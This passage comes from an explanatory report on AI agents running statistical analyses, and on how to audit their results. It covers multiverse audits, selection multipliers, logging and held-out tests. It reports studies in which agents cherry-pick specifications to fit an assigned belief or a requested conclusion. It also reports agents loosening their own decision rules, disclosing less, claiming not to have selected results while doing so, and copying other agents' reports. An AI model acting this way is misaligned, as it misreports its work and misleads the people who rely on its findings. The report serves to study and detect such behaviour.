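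The agents then read the five highest-rated reports. Among agents whose measures converged, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. But 87% of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were copying the reports, since no analytical argument would justify switching in both directions.

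Agreement among AI analysts is weak evidence if they have seen each other's work. Gao and Xiao ran each agent in a sealed environment because agents in earlier trials had found and copied other agents' output.

### Steering with a stated belief

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, distinguish an AI system's ability to reach correct conclusions from its integrity. A system has integrity, in their sense, if irrelevant hints about the desired result don't change its conclusions. Researchers test integrity by changing the persona, a short description of the kind of researcher the agent should act as.

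*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports such an experiment on four questions. They concerned the effects of immigration on attitudes to welfare, of coffee on health, of social media on the mental health of teenagers, and of gut bacteria on body weight. For each question, 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given one belief and another 20 were given the opposing one. All of them were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. Each agent went through the same ten rounds as in the m-value calculation, then chose one of its hundred specifications to report.

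On all four questions, the reports leaned towards the agents' assigned beliefs. For immigration, the researchers could compare the agents with human teams whose members held opposing views. The human teams on the two sides differed by 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much welfare support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point. The agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% as much. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with welfare attitudes, the agents still found support for their assigned beliefs, though the gap shrank to 0.8 points.

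Because the agents logged every specification, the researchers could see how the gap arose. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and their choice of which specification to report widened the gap further. In one case, two agents saw almost the same small negative association. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Either response could be reasonable, but each agent questioned the result only if it did not suit its belief. Gelman and Loken describe human researchers taking forking paths in much the same way.

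The agents also favoured different measures of immigration. Using the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while using the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The odds that an agent would use arrivals were about twice as high for the pro-immigration persona.

Reviewers who see only the final specification can't detect this selection. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), with no significant difference between reports from agents with opposing beliefs. In a sample of 40 reports, at least two of three human experts found no major error in 31. The reviewers judged whether each analysis was sound, and most were, but the agents had selected which sound analysis to report.

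Other experiments found much weaker effects. Two of Bertran and colleagues' personas described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible without encouraging a search for support, and their results differed only modestly. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. For both agents, the average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. Human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

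Newer models may be harder to steer, and Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest generation appears to resist persona-based steering. But the experiments also measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues compared a belief with a neutral prompt, which should produce a smaller gap than comparing two opposing beliefs. They also averaged all the estimates from each run, which hides any selection in the estimate an agent chooses to emphasise. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found a similar gap when it replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, and the tendency seems unlikely to have vanished between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The differences in design probably explain part of the difference in results, and running both designs on the same model would show how much.

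### Asking for the answer

Users can also ask an agent outright to find support for a claim. Bertran and colleagues wrote two personas that did this, one in much stronger terms. A larger share of runs supported the hypothesis under the strongest persona than under the sceptical one. The difference was 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 points for the trial of programming tools.

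The AI auditor rejected 23% of the analyses under the neutral prompt, but 53% and 57% under the two personas that asked for support. Leaving out the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. For Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate rose from 5% under the neutral prompt to 48% under the strongest persona, and for Qwen3 Coder 480B from 29% to 84%. The auditor also ran on Sonnet 4.5, so it may have been more lenient towards that model's analyses, but the Sonnet agents may also have followed the instructions more carefully.

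Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a request affects whether AI agents p-hack in a working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* They ran 640 sessions, covering four papers, eight prompts and two models, with ten runs of each combination. The agents refused some wordings and searched through specifications in response to others. A refusal therefore shows only that the agent recognised that particular request as improper, and a user may get the same search by describing it differently.

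Alizadeh and colleagues studied how agents turn a set of estimates into a verdict, a stage the other experiments mostly leave out. Their third prompt asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. The table shows in how many of the 20 runs the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

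| Prompt | Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| States an anti-immigration belief | 5 | 4 |
| Asks for the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 | 5 |

Claude Code's estimates barely changed. On average, 18.7% of the estimates in a run were significantly negative under the neutral prompt and 26.0% under the request for support, a difference well within chance variation. A specification curve of all its estimates would show that the request had almost no effect, even though its conclusions alone would suggest that the evidence had reversed. Human analysts' conclusions can also differ from their estimates. In the study by Breznau and his colleagues, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

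Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. One such rule might be to declare support if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 Claude Code plans contained a decision rule, compared with 8 under the request for support. Of the 12 runs without a rule under that request, at least 10 supported the hypothesis.

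This can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs supported the hypothesis in total, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so. Under the neutral prompt, none of the eleven runs with a rule did. So either the rules became easier to satisfy, or the agents ignored them or found results that met them. Alizadeh and colleagues identified three runs in which Claude Code openly loosened its standard, in one case treating p = 0.10 as sufficient. They also found that the number of plans requiring a certain number of significant estimates fell from six to two. Requiring an agent to write down a rule is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent writes the rule to suit the request.

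The same prompt had little effect on Codex, so we can't infer from one agent how another will behave. With 20 runs per condition, a rise from three to five is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Searching without an explicit request

Results under the neutral prompt in the immigration experiment give some reassuring evidence about whether agents search for a significant result without being asked. A Claude Code run produced about 53 estimates on average. With 18.7% of estimates significantly negative, an average run had roughly ten that it could have used to claim support, but only two of the 20 runs did so. Codex had fewer estimates per run but a higher share of negative ones, and three of its runs claimed support. Neither agent behaved like an analyst determined to find an effect. However, the agents could search the web, and the best-known study of this question had found no effect,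 so a preference for the published answer would also explain why so few runs claimed support.

Asking AI analysts for something interesting is a harder test, and people often do it. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants, half assigned to the programme at random. The programme had no effect on anything. The researchers asked agents for a compelling, defensible finding to motivate a team's next study, and let them explore the data freely.

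Gunsilius and colleagues tested four leading AI agents on simulated data with no effects. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A properly run test of one hypothesis fixed in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time.

The employment data contain nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. An analyst who ran one test on each of these eighteen measures would find at least one significant result by chance 1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 60% of the time if the measures were independent, and less often if they were correlated. Opus's 54% is close to that. Reaching GPT-6.1-Sol's 88% would take about 41 independent tests, so an agent would need to vary more than the outcome, for example by restricting the sample or changing the regression, both of which the researchers left open.

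It is fair to call this cherry-picking by the definition used here, because an agent that reports its strongest-looking result has chosen what to report by how it came out. But asking for one compelling finding strongly encourages this, and a human assistant might do the same. The result would do little harm if the agent presented it as a lead for the next study. The p-value is misleading, though, because it is calculated as if the test had been chosen in advance.

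Gunsilius and colleagues also measured selection in a way that does not require anyone to read the agent's reasoning. They take the analysis that the agent reported and run its code on many random subsamples of the data. They sort these into favourable subsamples, where the p-value is at least as small as the one reported, and the rest. Then they give subsamples of both kinds to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. The selection multiplier is

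λ = (rate of choosing the analysis on favourable subsamples) / (rate of choosing it overall)

An agent that chooses its analysis without regard to the result should have λ = 1. Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03, and its copies choose the same analysis in 40% of favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. The overall rate is 0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 20% = 20.6%, so λ = 40 / 20.6 = 1.94. Multiplying the p-value by λ gives a corrected value of 0.058, which is no longer significant.

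The results differed between agents. Asked for the most statistically compelling result from the data of a well-known 1994 minimum wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time, so it showed no sign of selecting on the result. With the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

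This method compares an agent only with itself, so researchers don't need a list of reasonable specifications or a guess about what an honest analyst would have done. But it requires the agent to choose the same analysis fairly often. If a broad prompt leads to a different analysis almost every time, researchers would need a very large number of runs to estimate λ.

### AI-written papers

Experiments show what AI agents do when researchers set a trap for them, so it would also help to check papers that agents wrote for other purposes. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes 651 papers that AI agents wrote without human guidance for the Social Catalyst Lab's APE project. The papers estimate the effects of policies and programmes, using real data and modern econometric methods. The post's title is a question about whether the agents p-hack. It used Claude Code to extract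 all the papers and an OpenAI model to analyse them.

Researchers could draw a p-curve of such a collection, as they do for published studies by humans, but the curve might not reveal selection. Faridani showed that choosing the largest of several correlated estimates can leave no trace in the curve, and an agent that tries many specifications on one data set does something similar. The agents' complete logs would be better evidence than their published p-values.

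### What the reports disclose

An AI analyst that tries many analyses is less of a problem if it says so. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents' behaviour varied across models and settings, and that some selected strongly while claiming that they had not. Others corrected their results for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count. An agent that looks at eighteen outcomes, drops ten that seem unpromising and corrects for the remaining eight will still report a p-value that is too small.

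The agents in the immigration experiment disclosed less when the prompt asked for support for the hypothesis. Under the neutral prompt, 10 of the 20 Claude Code conclusions quoted a decision rule from the plan, but only two did when the prompt asked for support. In one of the runs that asked for support, the agent acknowledged that its conclusion depended on which summary of the estimates it used, then chose the summary that supported the hypothesis. A careful reader could have learned that the result was fragile from the full report, but not from the verdict alone.

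In Bertran and colleagues' study, agents given the strongest persona were told not to mention in their reports that they were trying to make the data support the hypothesis. The reports are therefore a poor source of evidence, and the auditor used full transcripts instead. It flagged specification search and exaggerated conclusions far more often in runs where agents were asked to support the hypothesis. A user who receives only the final report does not have this evidence, and a user who asked for the search has no reason to share it.

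### Which findings rest on older models

Most of these figures come from models that their makers have since replaced. Bertran and colleagues used Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3. Gao and Xiao's pilot and *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* mainly used Claude 4.6 models, with checks on GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Alizadeh and colleagues used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Only Gunsilius and colleagues, writing in November 2026, tested Claude 5.5 models and the GPT-6 series.

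The 72% ideological gap was found in Sonnet 4.6, so it may not hold for current models. The jump from 2 to 18 supportive verdicts was found in Opus 4.7, and the experiment would have to be repeated to learn whether Opus 5.5 behaves the same way. Variation is likely to last longer, because it comes partly from questions with several valid answers. A better model still can't tell whether "volume" means dollars or shares unless the user says which.

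Selection also persists in more capable models. The 54% and 88% figures come from some of the newest models in these studies. The earlier experiments used different prompts and data, so the figures aren't directly comparable and don't show that the problem is getting worse.

Replacing a model also doesn't change the analyses it has already produced. If the mayor's office used Sonnet 4.6 in the spring of 2026, the announced fall in accidents still reflects how that model responded to her prompt.

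## Auditing an AI-generated analysis step by step

Suppose a newspaper wants to check the 20% fall in accidents that the mayor's AI analyst reported. Reading the report or running the same AI analyst again wouldn't be enough. In Gao and Xiao's agentic multiverse analysis, AI agents reproduce a reported result, list alternative analyses and run them. Gao and Xiao tested this procedure on ten published studies by human researchers. An auditor could follow the same steps with an AI analyst's work, but the test doesn't show how often those steps would catch an AI analyst's errors.

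### The eight steps

1. One agent records the claim: the reported estimate, its direction and where it appears. A person checks this record before the audit goes any further.
2. A second agent reproduces the estimate from the same data. If it can't, the audit stops.
3. A third agent lists the forks and every plausible option at each, including options it suspects are wrong. It must name the variable or file that each option would use.
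4. A fourth agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using Simonsohn and colleagues' three conditions, and gives a reason. It then picks the four to eight forks that seem to matter most and combines their valid options, plus a few questionable ones, into a grid of 100 to 250 specifications.
5. The fourth agent also writes down how to calculate the p-values. At this point nobody has estimated any alternative.
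6. A fifth agent writes and runs a script for the grid. If a specification won't run, the script has to record the failure instead of substituting something similar.
7. A sixth agent reviews the script, recalculates three randomly chosen specifications and sends back any serious error for correction.
8. Only then do agents read the results. One looks up what the original authors wrote about the forks that matter most, and another writes a report in which a script generates every number.

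For the city, the first agent would record that accidents among all drivers fell 20% in the first year of the law, and the second would recalculate that figure. The third would list possible baselines, follow-up periods, groups of drivers and perhaps ways of counting licence holders. The fourth would set aside the figures for young drivers and for two years of follow-up, because they answer other questions. With the three baselines used earlier, the remaining specifications give falls of 20.0%, 10.6% and 7.3%. The conclusion would be that accidents fell with all three baselines, but that the other two gave roughly half the announced 20% or less. The fourth agent might also have to write that no p-value is valid, since the city has no comparison town.

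### Why each agent sees so little

An agent that both listed and rated the options could protect a result by leaving out the ones that would undermine it, and nobody would notice. When a different agent does the rating, each rejected option stays on record with the reason for rejecting it. Across the ten studies, the agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid, so the person in charge can review the 281 rejections.

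Choosing the method for computing p-values is an early step because it can decide the verdict. In one of the ten studies, which used random assignment, the authors' method made their result significant at the 5% level, but a test that redraws the random assignment gave p = 0.229. An agent that had seen both results could have picked the method to get a particular verdict.

Hiding outcomes matters most when agents have to build the data themselves, as they did for most of the 324 finance papers. Building a data set involves many small decisions, such as which firms to drop and how to treat missing values. An agent that could see the effect of each decision might keep adjusting until it matched the published number, and the audit would then confirm even a cherry-picked result. Gao and Xiao therefore let these agents check their work against published sample sizes and descriptive statistics,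 but not run any regression of an outcome on the treatment. In the city's case, an agent assembling the records could check the number of licence holders in each year, but not calculate the change in accidents after the law.

Similar rules apply to the agent that reproduces the estimate. It implements the method once, as the paper describes it, and may not choose between two readings of the paper by checking which gives a result closer to the published figure. If its estimate differs from that figure by more than 10% after allowing for rounding, another agent looks for mistakes in the data and code. That agent has to write down each suspected mistake, with the evidence, before it estimates how much a correction would change the result.

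The agent that wrote the code is a poor reviewer of it, because it assumes that each line does what its label describes. In the ten studies, the reviewing agents found five errors bad enough to make the results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems. One coding agent had labelled an invalid shuffling procedure a randomisation test. Another had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, but had let the real effect leak into it. Both mistakes would have produced plausible numbers, and the reviewing agents caught them before the human researchers looked at the files.

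Agents must also work without seeing other people's conclusions about the paper. In the 324-paper study, agents could not read any critique, replication or reanalysis of the paper they were auditing, and each paper came with a list of 6 to 49 forbidden sources. Otherwise, an agent could build its grid around a weakness that someone had already found.

### The test on ten published studies

Gao and Xiao took the ten studies from a leading management journal's archive of more than 400 sets of data and code. They chose three while building the system, drew five at random from a single year and picked two for their subject matter. They dropped none after seeing the results, and they don't name the studies, to protect the original authors' reputations.

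The agents reproduced every main estimate to within rounding or a few hundredths of a percent. They then ran 1,755 specifications. In the table, a specification counts as supporting the claim if its estimate has the published sign and p < 0.05. Two studies have separate figures for two outcomes or two analyses.

| Study | Specifications | Published sign | Claim kept | What the verdict depends on most |
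|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | How to define the outcome |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% | How to group observations for the standard error |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | How to group observations for the standard error |
| D | 96 and 96 | 99% and 40% | 78% and 7% | Which of two outcomes to look at |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Whether places already treated can serve as comparisons |
| F | 96 and 74 | 100% and 68% | 67% and 20% | How the treatment enters the regression |
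| G | 110 | 95% | 17% | A data-cleaning rule and the choice of test |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | The choice of test |
| I | 168 | 64% | 10% | Whether to control for an earlier trend |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Whether to trust a result that fails a placebo test |

No study's claim held in every specification. Studies A and F came closest. Study A's estimate was positive in all 216 specifications, and study F's main claim held in every specification that used the authors' preferred form of the regression.

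The shares don't show how different the studies' problems were. Study C calculated its standard errors as if smaller units within an area were independent, although the treatment applied to whole areas. Grouping the observations by area raised the p-value of the study's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.150. The effect didn't shrink, since the median estimate was about 1.2 times the published one. In study E, the direction of the effect was wrong. The published estimate came entirely from comparisons with places that had already received the treatment, and without those comparisons most estimates had the opposite sign.

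The share of specifications that keep a study's claim can make the result look stronger or weaker than it is. Study J's claim held in 47% of specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the treatment had happened, so something else probably produced it. Study A's claim held in only 30%, but the direction of its effect never changed. The audit mainly revised the size of that effect. Some of the study's control variables could themselves have responded to the treatment, and without them the median effect was about half the published one.

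Five of the ten papers gave an assurance that their own data did not support. One stated that grouping observations at the level of the treatment made no difference, but every main specification lost significance when the agents did so. Another reported similar results when some of the treated groups were left out, but the agents' estimate fell to about zero. Study A reported that its result did not depend on how the outcome was defined, but 58% of specifications were significant with the paper's definition and 2% with the alternative. The other two assurances concerned diagnostic checks that came out worse than reported. But when authors explained their reasons for a particular choice, the audit often supported them. The most damaging choices were usually ones that the papers hardly discussed.

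The ten audits cost $553 in total at list prices, with a median of $56 each and a range of $28 to $96. The agents worked for a median of 3.2 hours per study. These figures apply only when the data and code are ready to use. In the finance study, where they mostly weren't, the median paper took about 88 agents, and ten sampled runs took a median of 22 hours from start to finish.

Gao and Xiao don't know how often their procedure raises a false alarm, because they haven't tested it on studies known to be robust or on studies with deliberately planted flaws.

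### Checking options instead of whole scripts

If a city ran its AI analyst two hundred times, nobody would have time to read all the scripts. Bertran and colleagues dealt with this by having an AI auditor pass or reject each analysis as a whole. A single bad choice can then disqualify an otherwise sound analysis, and a pass doesn't show which choices are open to doubt. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that lets an auditor check the evidence and stated reasons for each option separately.

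The tool starts with the code. A language model divides each script into passages that contain an analytic decision and passages that don't, covering every line. It similarly divides the written report into claims, then links each decision in the code to the sentences that describe it. Next, it groups identical decisions from different scripts into one option, keeping uncertain matches separate because a wrong merger would make analysts appear to agree when they didn't. It then groups the options into forks. Two options belong to different forks if one competent analyst could do both in the same script. Otherwise, they are alternatives at the same fork.

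The tool keeps each option linked to the lines of code and the sentences behind it. An auditor who doubts an option can find every analysis that used it, read the reasons given, and set that choice aside while keeping the rest of the analysis. The tool sends uncertain groupings to a person, who also decides which options are acceptable.

Balaji and colleagues applied it to 223 analyses of the red-card data, 204 by AI analysts running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 by human teams from the original study. The tool found 3,946 decisions, which it grouped into 777 options at 317 forks. Few analyses reached most of these forks. To find the important ones, Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options,

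1 / Σ sⱼ²

where sⱼ is the share of analyses that took option j, and never reaching the fork counts as an option. Two equally popular options give 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives 1.2. Seventeen forks had a value above 1.5 and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses. Among the forks they examined, the method for calculating standard errors was the one most closely linked to whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. This is only a guide to where an auditor should look first, because nobody assigned the choices at random.

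The reports were a poor record of the code. A reader given only the reports could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' scripts and about 53% of those in the human teams' scripts. Between 7% and 9% of decisions had no matching statement in the report, although this figure roughly doubled in one comparison when a different Claude model did the reading. A checklist written in advance also misses many decisions. Bertran and colleagues had sorted their agents' decisions with a fixed list, and 60% of the decision points that the tool found most often were missing from it.

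The tool's display shows which forks account for the variation in results but not which option would push a result up or down. Balaji and colleagues left out the direction on purpose, because a reviewer who knows which option favours her conclusion may find reasons to prefer it. Gao and Xiao hide outcomes from the agents that build the data for the same reason.

Two independent runs of the tool agreed on all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached. They disagreed about rare ones, and repeated runs on identical input found between about 281 and 317 forks. The exercise cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis. It covered one data set, and Balaji and colleagues haven't yet tested the tool with outside users. The tool also uses Claude models to read analyses that a Claude model wrote, so it may miss what the analyst missed.

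### How an audit goes wrong

The hardest failure to notice is a fork that no agent lists. Gao and Xiao repeated all ten audits with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the Claude models. For study I, the claim held in 10% of specifications in the Claude audit and 46% in the GPT audit. The treated and comparison groups were already on different trends before treatment, and the GPT agents never proposed controlling for this. Whenever Gao and Xiao saw one model miss a decisive fork, the result looked more robust than it did in the other audit.

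A single audit can't reveal such a gap, which shows only when lists from different models disagree. If the AI analyst and the auditor run on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence. Combining lists from several companies' models helps, but those models may still share a gap. In the earlier pilot, most human teams chose a method that none of the 150 agents used. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the list and check whether a whole type of method is missing.

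Wrong validity ratings are easier to spot because the reasons are recorded. The Claude and GPT audits gave the same rating to 221 of the 334 options that both listed (66%). They agreed more often about estimation methods (74%) than about what to measure and in whom (60%). Their overall verdicts matched for six of the ten studies, and three of the four disagreements came from the method used to calculate p-values. In study D, the claim held for the first outcome in 78% of specifications under one audit's method. The other audit found no support for study D on the grounds that it had too few treated and untreated units for any informative test. For study H, the share of specifications supporting the claim was 0% with one method and 38% with the other. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, rated the options for four studies and approved no p-value for two of them.

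A verdict that flips when someone restores a rejected option is a warning sign. Nobody can review hundreds of ratings with equal care, so the human auditor should read the reasons given for the ratings at the one or two forks that decide the verdict, and for any rating of the analyst's own choice as invalid. She should also check the forks that the grid doesn't vary. In the 324-paper study, 40 grids held a fork fixed at an option that the rating agent had rated invalid, usually the paper's own choice.

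An incomplete description of the methods can stop an audit at the second step. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original data and a description of the methods for 48 papers that people had already reproduced. The agents never saw the code, the results or the papers. The agents recovered most of the published results, but success varied considerably between models and papers. Kohler and colleagues traced the failures partly to mistakes by the agents and partly to papers that left out necessary details.

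*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports that the amount of detail language models were given about the methods made no meaningful difference to how well they reproduced findings. The two results may be compatible, because even a long description can omit the small data-cleaning decision that matters. A failed reproduction doesn't show who was at fault. The human auditor should first compare the number of observations, since a mismatch suggests the two analyses used different samples, and then ask for the code.

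Having the code removes most of the guesswork, but an audit can still fail. *PaperRepro* (2026) describes a system that reruns published code and scores how well the results match. It notes that existing agents often concentrate on running the original scripts and neglect to capture the results. A person should therefore confirm that the audit compared actual numbers, because a script can run without reproducing the result.

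Finally, the auditor may be unable to get the data. Gao and Xiao considered 620 entries for the finance study and dropped 228 of them for this reason, more often because the data were restricted, proprietary or collected by hand than because their own copies of the databases lacked them. Readers may assume that an analysis dropped this way passed the audit. If the agents substitute another source, the audit partly tests different data.

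Processed data cause a subtler problem because they leave the auditor fewer choices to test. For one of the ten management studies, Gao and Xiao rebuilt the outcome from public records, which let them test choices already made in the study's processed file. The human auditor should check that the audit started from the same files as the analyst did, and note which decisions predate those files. If the data are confidential, she must also decide whether AI agents may see them. Gao and Xiao warn against sending unpublished data to commercial AI systems without consent and suitable safeguards.

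### What the auditor needs from the AI analyst

An auditor can check only what the AI analyst or its user saved. She needs:

- The data, both in the rawest form the analyst received and as the final file it analysed.
- The code for every step from the raw data to the reported number, because the written report leaves out many of the decisions.
- The prompts, word for word, with the model's name and the date. They show whether the user stated a belief or asked for support, and which model the findings about steering apply to.
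- A log of every analysis run, including abandoned ones and sessions that the user restarted.
- The estimand, written down before the analysis began.

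## Whether such analyses should be required of AI

If the mayor's office kept none of these files, the newspaper can't audit the 20%. A rule could require the office to publish the files, or to publish the alternative results itself. Bertran and colleagues argue that a specification curve or something similar should accompany every AI-generated analysis, and that analysts should disclose their exact prompts just as they disclose code and data.

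The concern is that sound analyses are now so easy to produce that anyone can run an AI analyst repeatedly and keep the result she likes. This matters most when the result feeds into policy, regulation or public health guidelines. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, one agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Suppose a mayor wants a particular answer and a neutral prompt gives it one time in ten, the rate at which Claude Code supported the hypothesis in Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration experiment. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten supports her is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and all ten cost about $17. She could publish the prompt and code from that run, and both would look blameless. Disclosing prompts exposes a user who asks for a particular result, but not one who repeats a neutral question until she gets it.

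AI analysts can also make a disagreement look more certain than it is. On immigration, AI agents with opposing beliefs reported estimates closer together than those of human teams with opposing beliefs. But the agents' Z-values were 5.7 apart on average, versus 0.6 for the human teams, so a reader who judges evidence by statistical significance would see two confident and contradictory findings.

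A requirement is also easier to justify because running many analyses with AI costs little. Bertran and colleagues point out that researchers used to list the alternative analyses by hand, whereas AI analysts could make the exercise routine. A user who can pay for ten runs to find a favourable result can also report all ten.

### Four possible rules

A requirement could take at least four forms.

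| Rule | What the analyst publishes | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full multiverse | Every reasonable specification, with its result | A fragile result, or a reported figure at the edge of the range | A list chosen to flatter, and errors that all specifications share |
| Preregistered curve | The same, with the estimand and the list fixed before anyone sees results | Options added or dropped to suit the outcome | A plan written after secret trial runs, and options nobody thought of |
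| Complete log | Every analysis in the order the agent ran it, including abandoned ones | A search for a favourable result, or a drift away from the question | Deleted sessions, and reasonable analyses that nobody ran |
| Held-out data | How the chosen analysis performs on data the search did not use | Patterns that arose by chance in the searched data | Biases in both parts of the data |

Reporting the full multiverse requires the least trust, because anyone with the accident records can rerun the specifications without relying on what the mayor's office says about how it chose the figure.

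Preregistering a curve proves little when the records already exist, because an agent could run all twelve specifications before the office files its plan. Under the strictest category in *TOP 2025*, an independent party certifies that the researchers shared their analysis plan at an appropriate time. For old records, that party would also have the much harder task of establishing that nobody had already run the analyses.

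A log can reveal the selection itself only if it is complete, and the user usually controls the files. The company that runs the model could keep the log on its own servers, where the user couldn't delete sessions with unwelcome results. Users might object on privacy grounds, and such a rule wouldn't cover people who run models on their own computers.

Testing on held-out data would not help the city much. Its analyst could let the agent search a random half of the drivers, then test the agent's chosen analysis on the other half. But if an icy winter caused the accidents of 2021, both halves would show a fall of about 20%. Holding back the records for 2023 would not help either, because the rate that year was still 15% below the 2021 baseline. A fairer test would use another city that passed the same law.

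### A logged search with a final test

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines a log with held-out data. The task was to merge 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into a single, more accurate one. The simple average is known to be hard to beat. In 2019, Diebold and Shin proposed a method that drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the rest towards equality, but they did not settle how to choose its two settings in real time. Shin asked agents in Claude Code to find a way.

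Each agent worked with four files: written instructions, a scoring program it was not allowed to change, a script it could edit, and a log that recorded each attempt as kept, discarded or crashed. The agent changed the script, scored the result, and kept the change only if the score improved. The score was the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared forecast error) for 65 quarters from late 2000 to the end of 2016. Three separate runs made 661 attempts in total. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, so the agents could not have found them in their files.

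The table shows how each run's final method compared with the simple average. A negative number means a smaller error.

| | Data used in the search | Held-out data | Held-out data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | −14% | −6% | −14% |
| Run 2 | −49% | −19% | −26% |
| Run 3 | −19% | +9% | +17% |

Run 3 did better than Run 1 on the search data. On the held-out data, Run 3 did worse than the simple average, while Run 1 still beat the average. Run 2 remained the best, but its advantage shrank by more than half. One would expect this if part of each improvement came from fitting quirks of the earlier years.

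The test is weaker evidence that Runs 1 and 2 work. It covers only 36 held-out quarters, and neither improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.13 in one-sided tests). Shin warns that such a small test has little power, and that a language model may remember economic events from the held-out years. A researcher could also easily cherry-pick again by scoring all three runs on the holdout and publishing only Run 2, but Shin reports all three.

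The instructions barred the agents from combining the 2019 method with others, but also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. All the runs began by tuning the method they were given. Run 2 then switched to an approach that ranks the forecasters and corrects their bias. Run 3 stayed closest to the assignment and did worst on the new data. Someone who saw only the scores and not the log might conclude that Run 2 had solved the tuning problem, when it had largely replaced the method. In a study of cause and effect, replacing the method like this could change the estimand.

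Forecasts suit this procedure because they can eventually be checked against what happened. No later data will reveal the true effect of the city's law, so a holdout could test only whether the pattern in the records persists. Shin also notes that the procedure does not replace a formal correction for having searched among possible analyses.

### Asking the agent to break the claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that users ask agents to meet a "falsification-first" standard. Under this standard, an agent should mainly look for ways a claim could fail, and a result is incomplete until it includes the best attempt to refute it. The agent would propose other explanations, then run checks that should overturn the conclusion if it came from confounding, a skewed sample, poor measurement or an arbitrary choice. Researchers have always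 known they should do this, but under pressure to publish, one more check was rarely worth the time. Fa and Culjak argue that leaving out these checks is harder to excuse now that agents can run them with almost no effort.

The city's accident rates also changed this much when there was no new law. The rate for all drivers rose 22% between 2020 and 2021, from 49 to 60, so a 20% change in one year is weak evidence that the law did anything. This obvious check takes one division and is more useful to a reader than another hundred specifications.

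Fa and Culjak's own demonstration shows a difficulty. They gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018. They prompted one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents had to make defensible choices, and each produced the result it was asked for. The table gives the change in score on a depression questionnaire (0 to 27) for each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D.

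| Agent's goal | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

The results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval, which is more than twice as wide as the first's, so the second agent's estimate is too imprecise to rule out the link. An agent told to break a claim can therefore appear to succeed by choosing a weak analysis, such as one that discards much of the sample. A falsification rule should count a failed check against a claim only if the check was precise enough to have detected the effect.

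An agent can also refute only so much by reanalysing the same data. Fa and Culjak describe POPPER, a 2025 system that designs a series of tests to disprove a hypothesis while controlling the false positive rate. It did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time, but it works only on existing databases. Fa and Culjak conclude that without an experiment, an agent's findings in the empirical sciences are hypotheses, not publishable conclusions. That standard is too strict for a city deciding whether to keep a law, since it may never get an experiment, but its decision could still reflect how uncertain the evidence is.

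### Objections to a requirement

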